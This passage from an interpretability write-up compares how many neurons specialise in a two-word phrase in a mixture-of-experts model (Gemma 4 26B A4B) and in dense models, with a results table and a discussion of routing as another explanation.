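Mixture-of-experts models offer a less artificial test, because developers already use them for efficiency. Each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 128 routed experts per layer with 704 neurons each, or 90,112 neurons in all, and uses eight of these experts per token. It also has a shared expert that is always active. Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary dense model, has 10,240 neurons per layer.

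If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, more neurons should specialise in a model that has more of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore repeated the two-word phrase test on Gemma 4.

| Model and units | Right phrase (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons outside the routed experts | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons in the routed experts | 20.1 |
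| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 75.6 |

The difference within Gemma 4 is the most useful, because both sets of neurons come from the same model and training data. This difference fits the idea that rare phrases share neurons when neurons are scarce. Routing could also produce it, since a neuron in a routed expert can respond only when the router selects that expert, and the router may already have separated the phrase from most other text. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models with the same number of neurons, with and without routing.

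Importance also seems to be concentrated in a few experts. Over 23 short prompts, one or two experts had most of the routed experts' influence in a layer. But in most layers, the routed experts together had less influence than the shared one, whose neurons appear to be largely polysemantic. The effect of patching neurons in such a model could therefore be concentrated for a rare phrase but diffuse for whatever the shared expert handles. Nobody has yet run that comparison with real patches.
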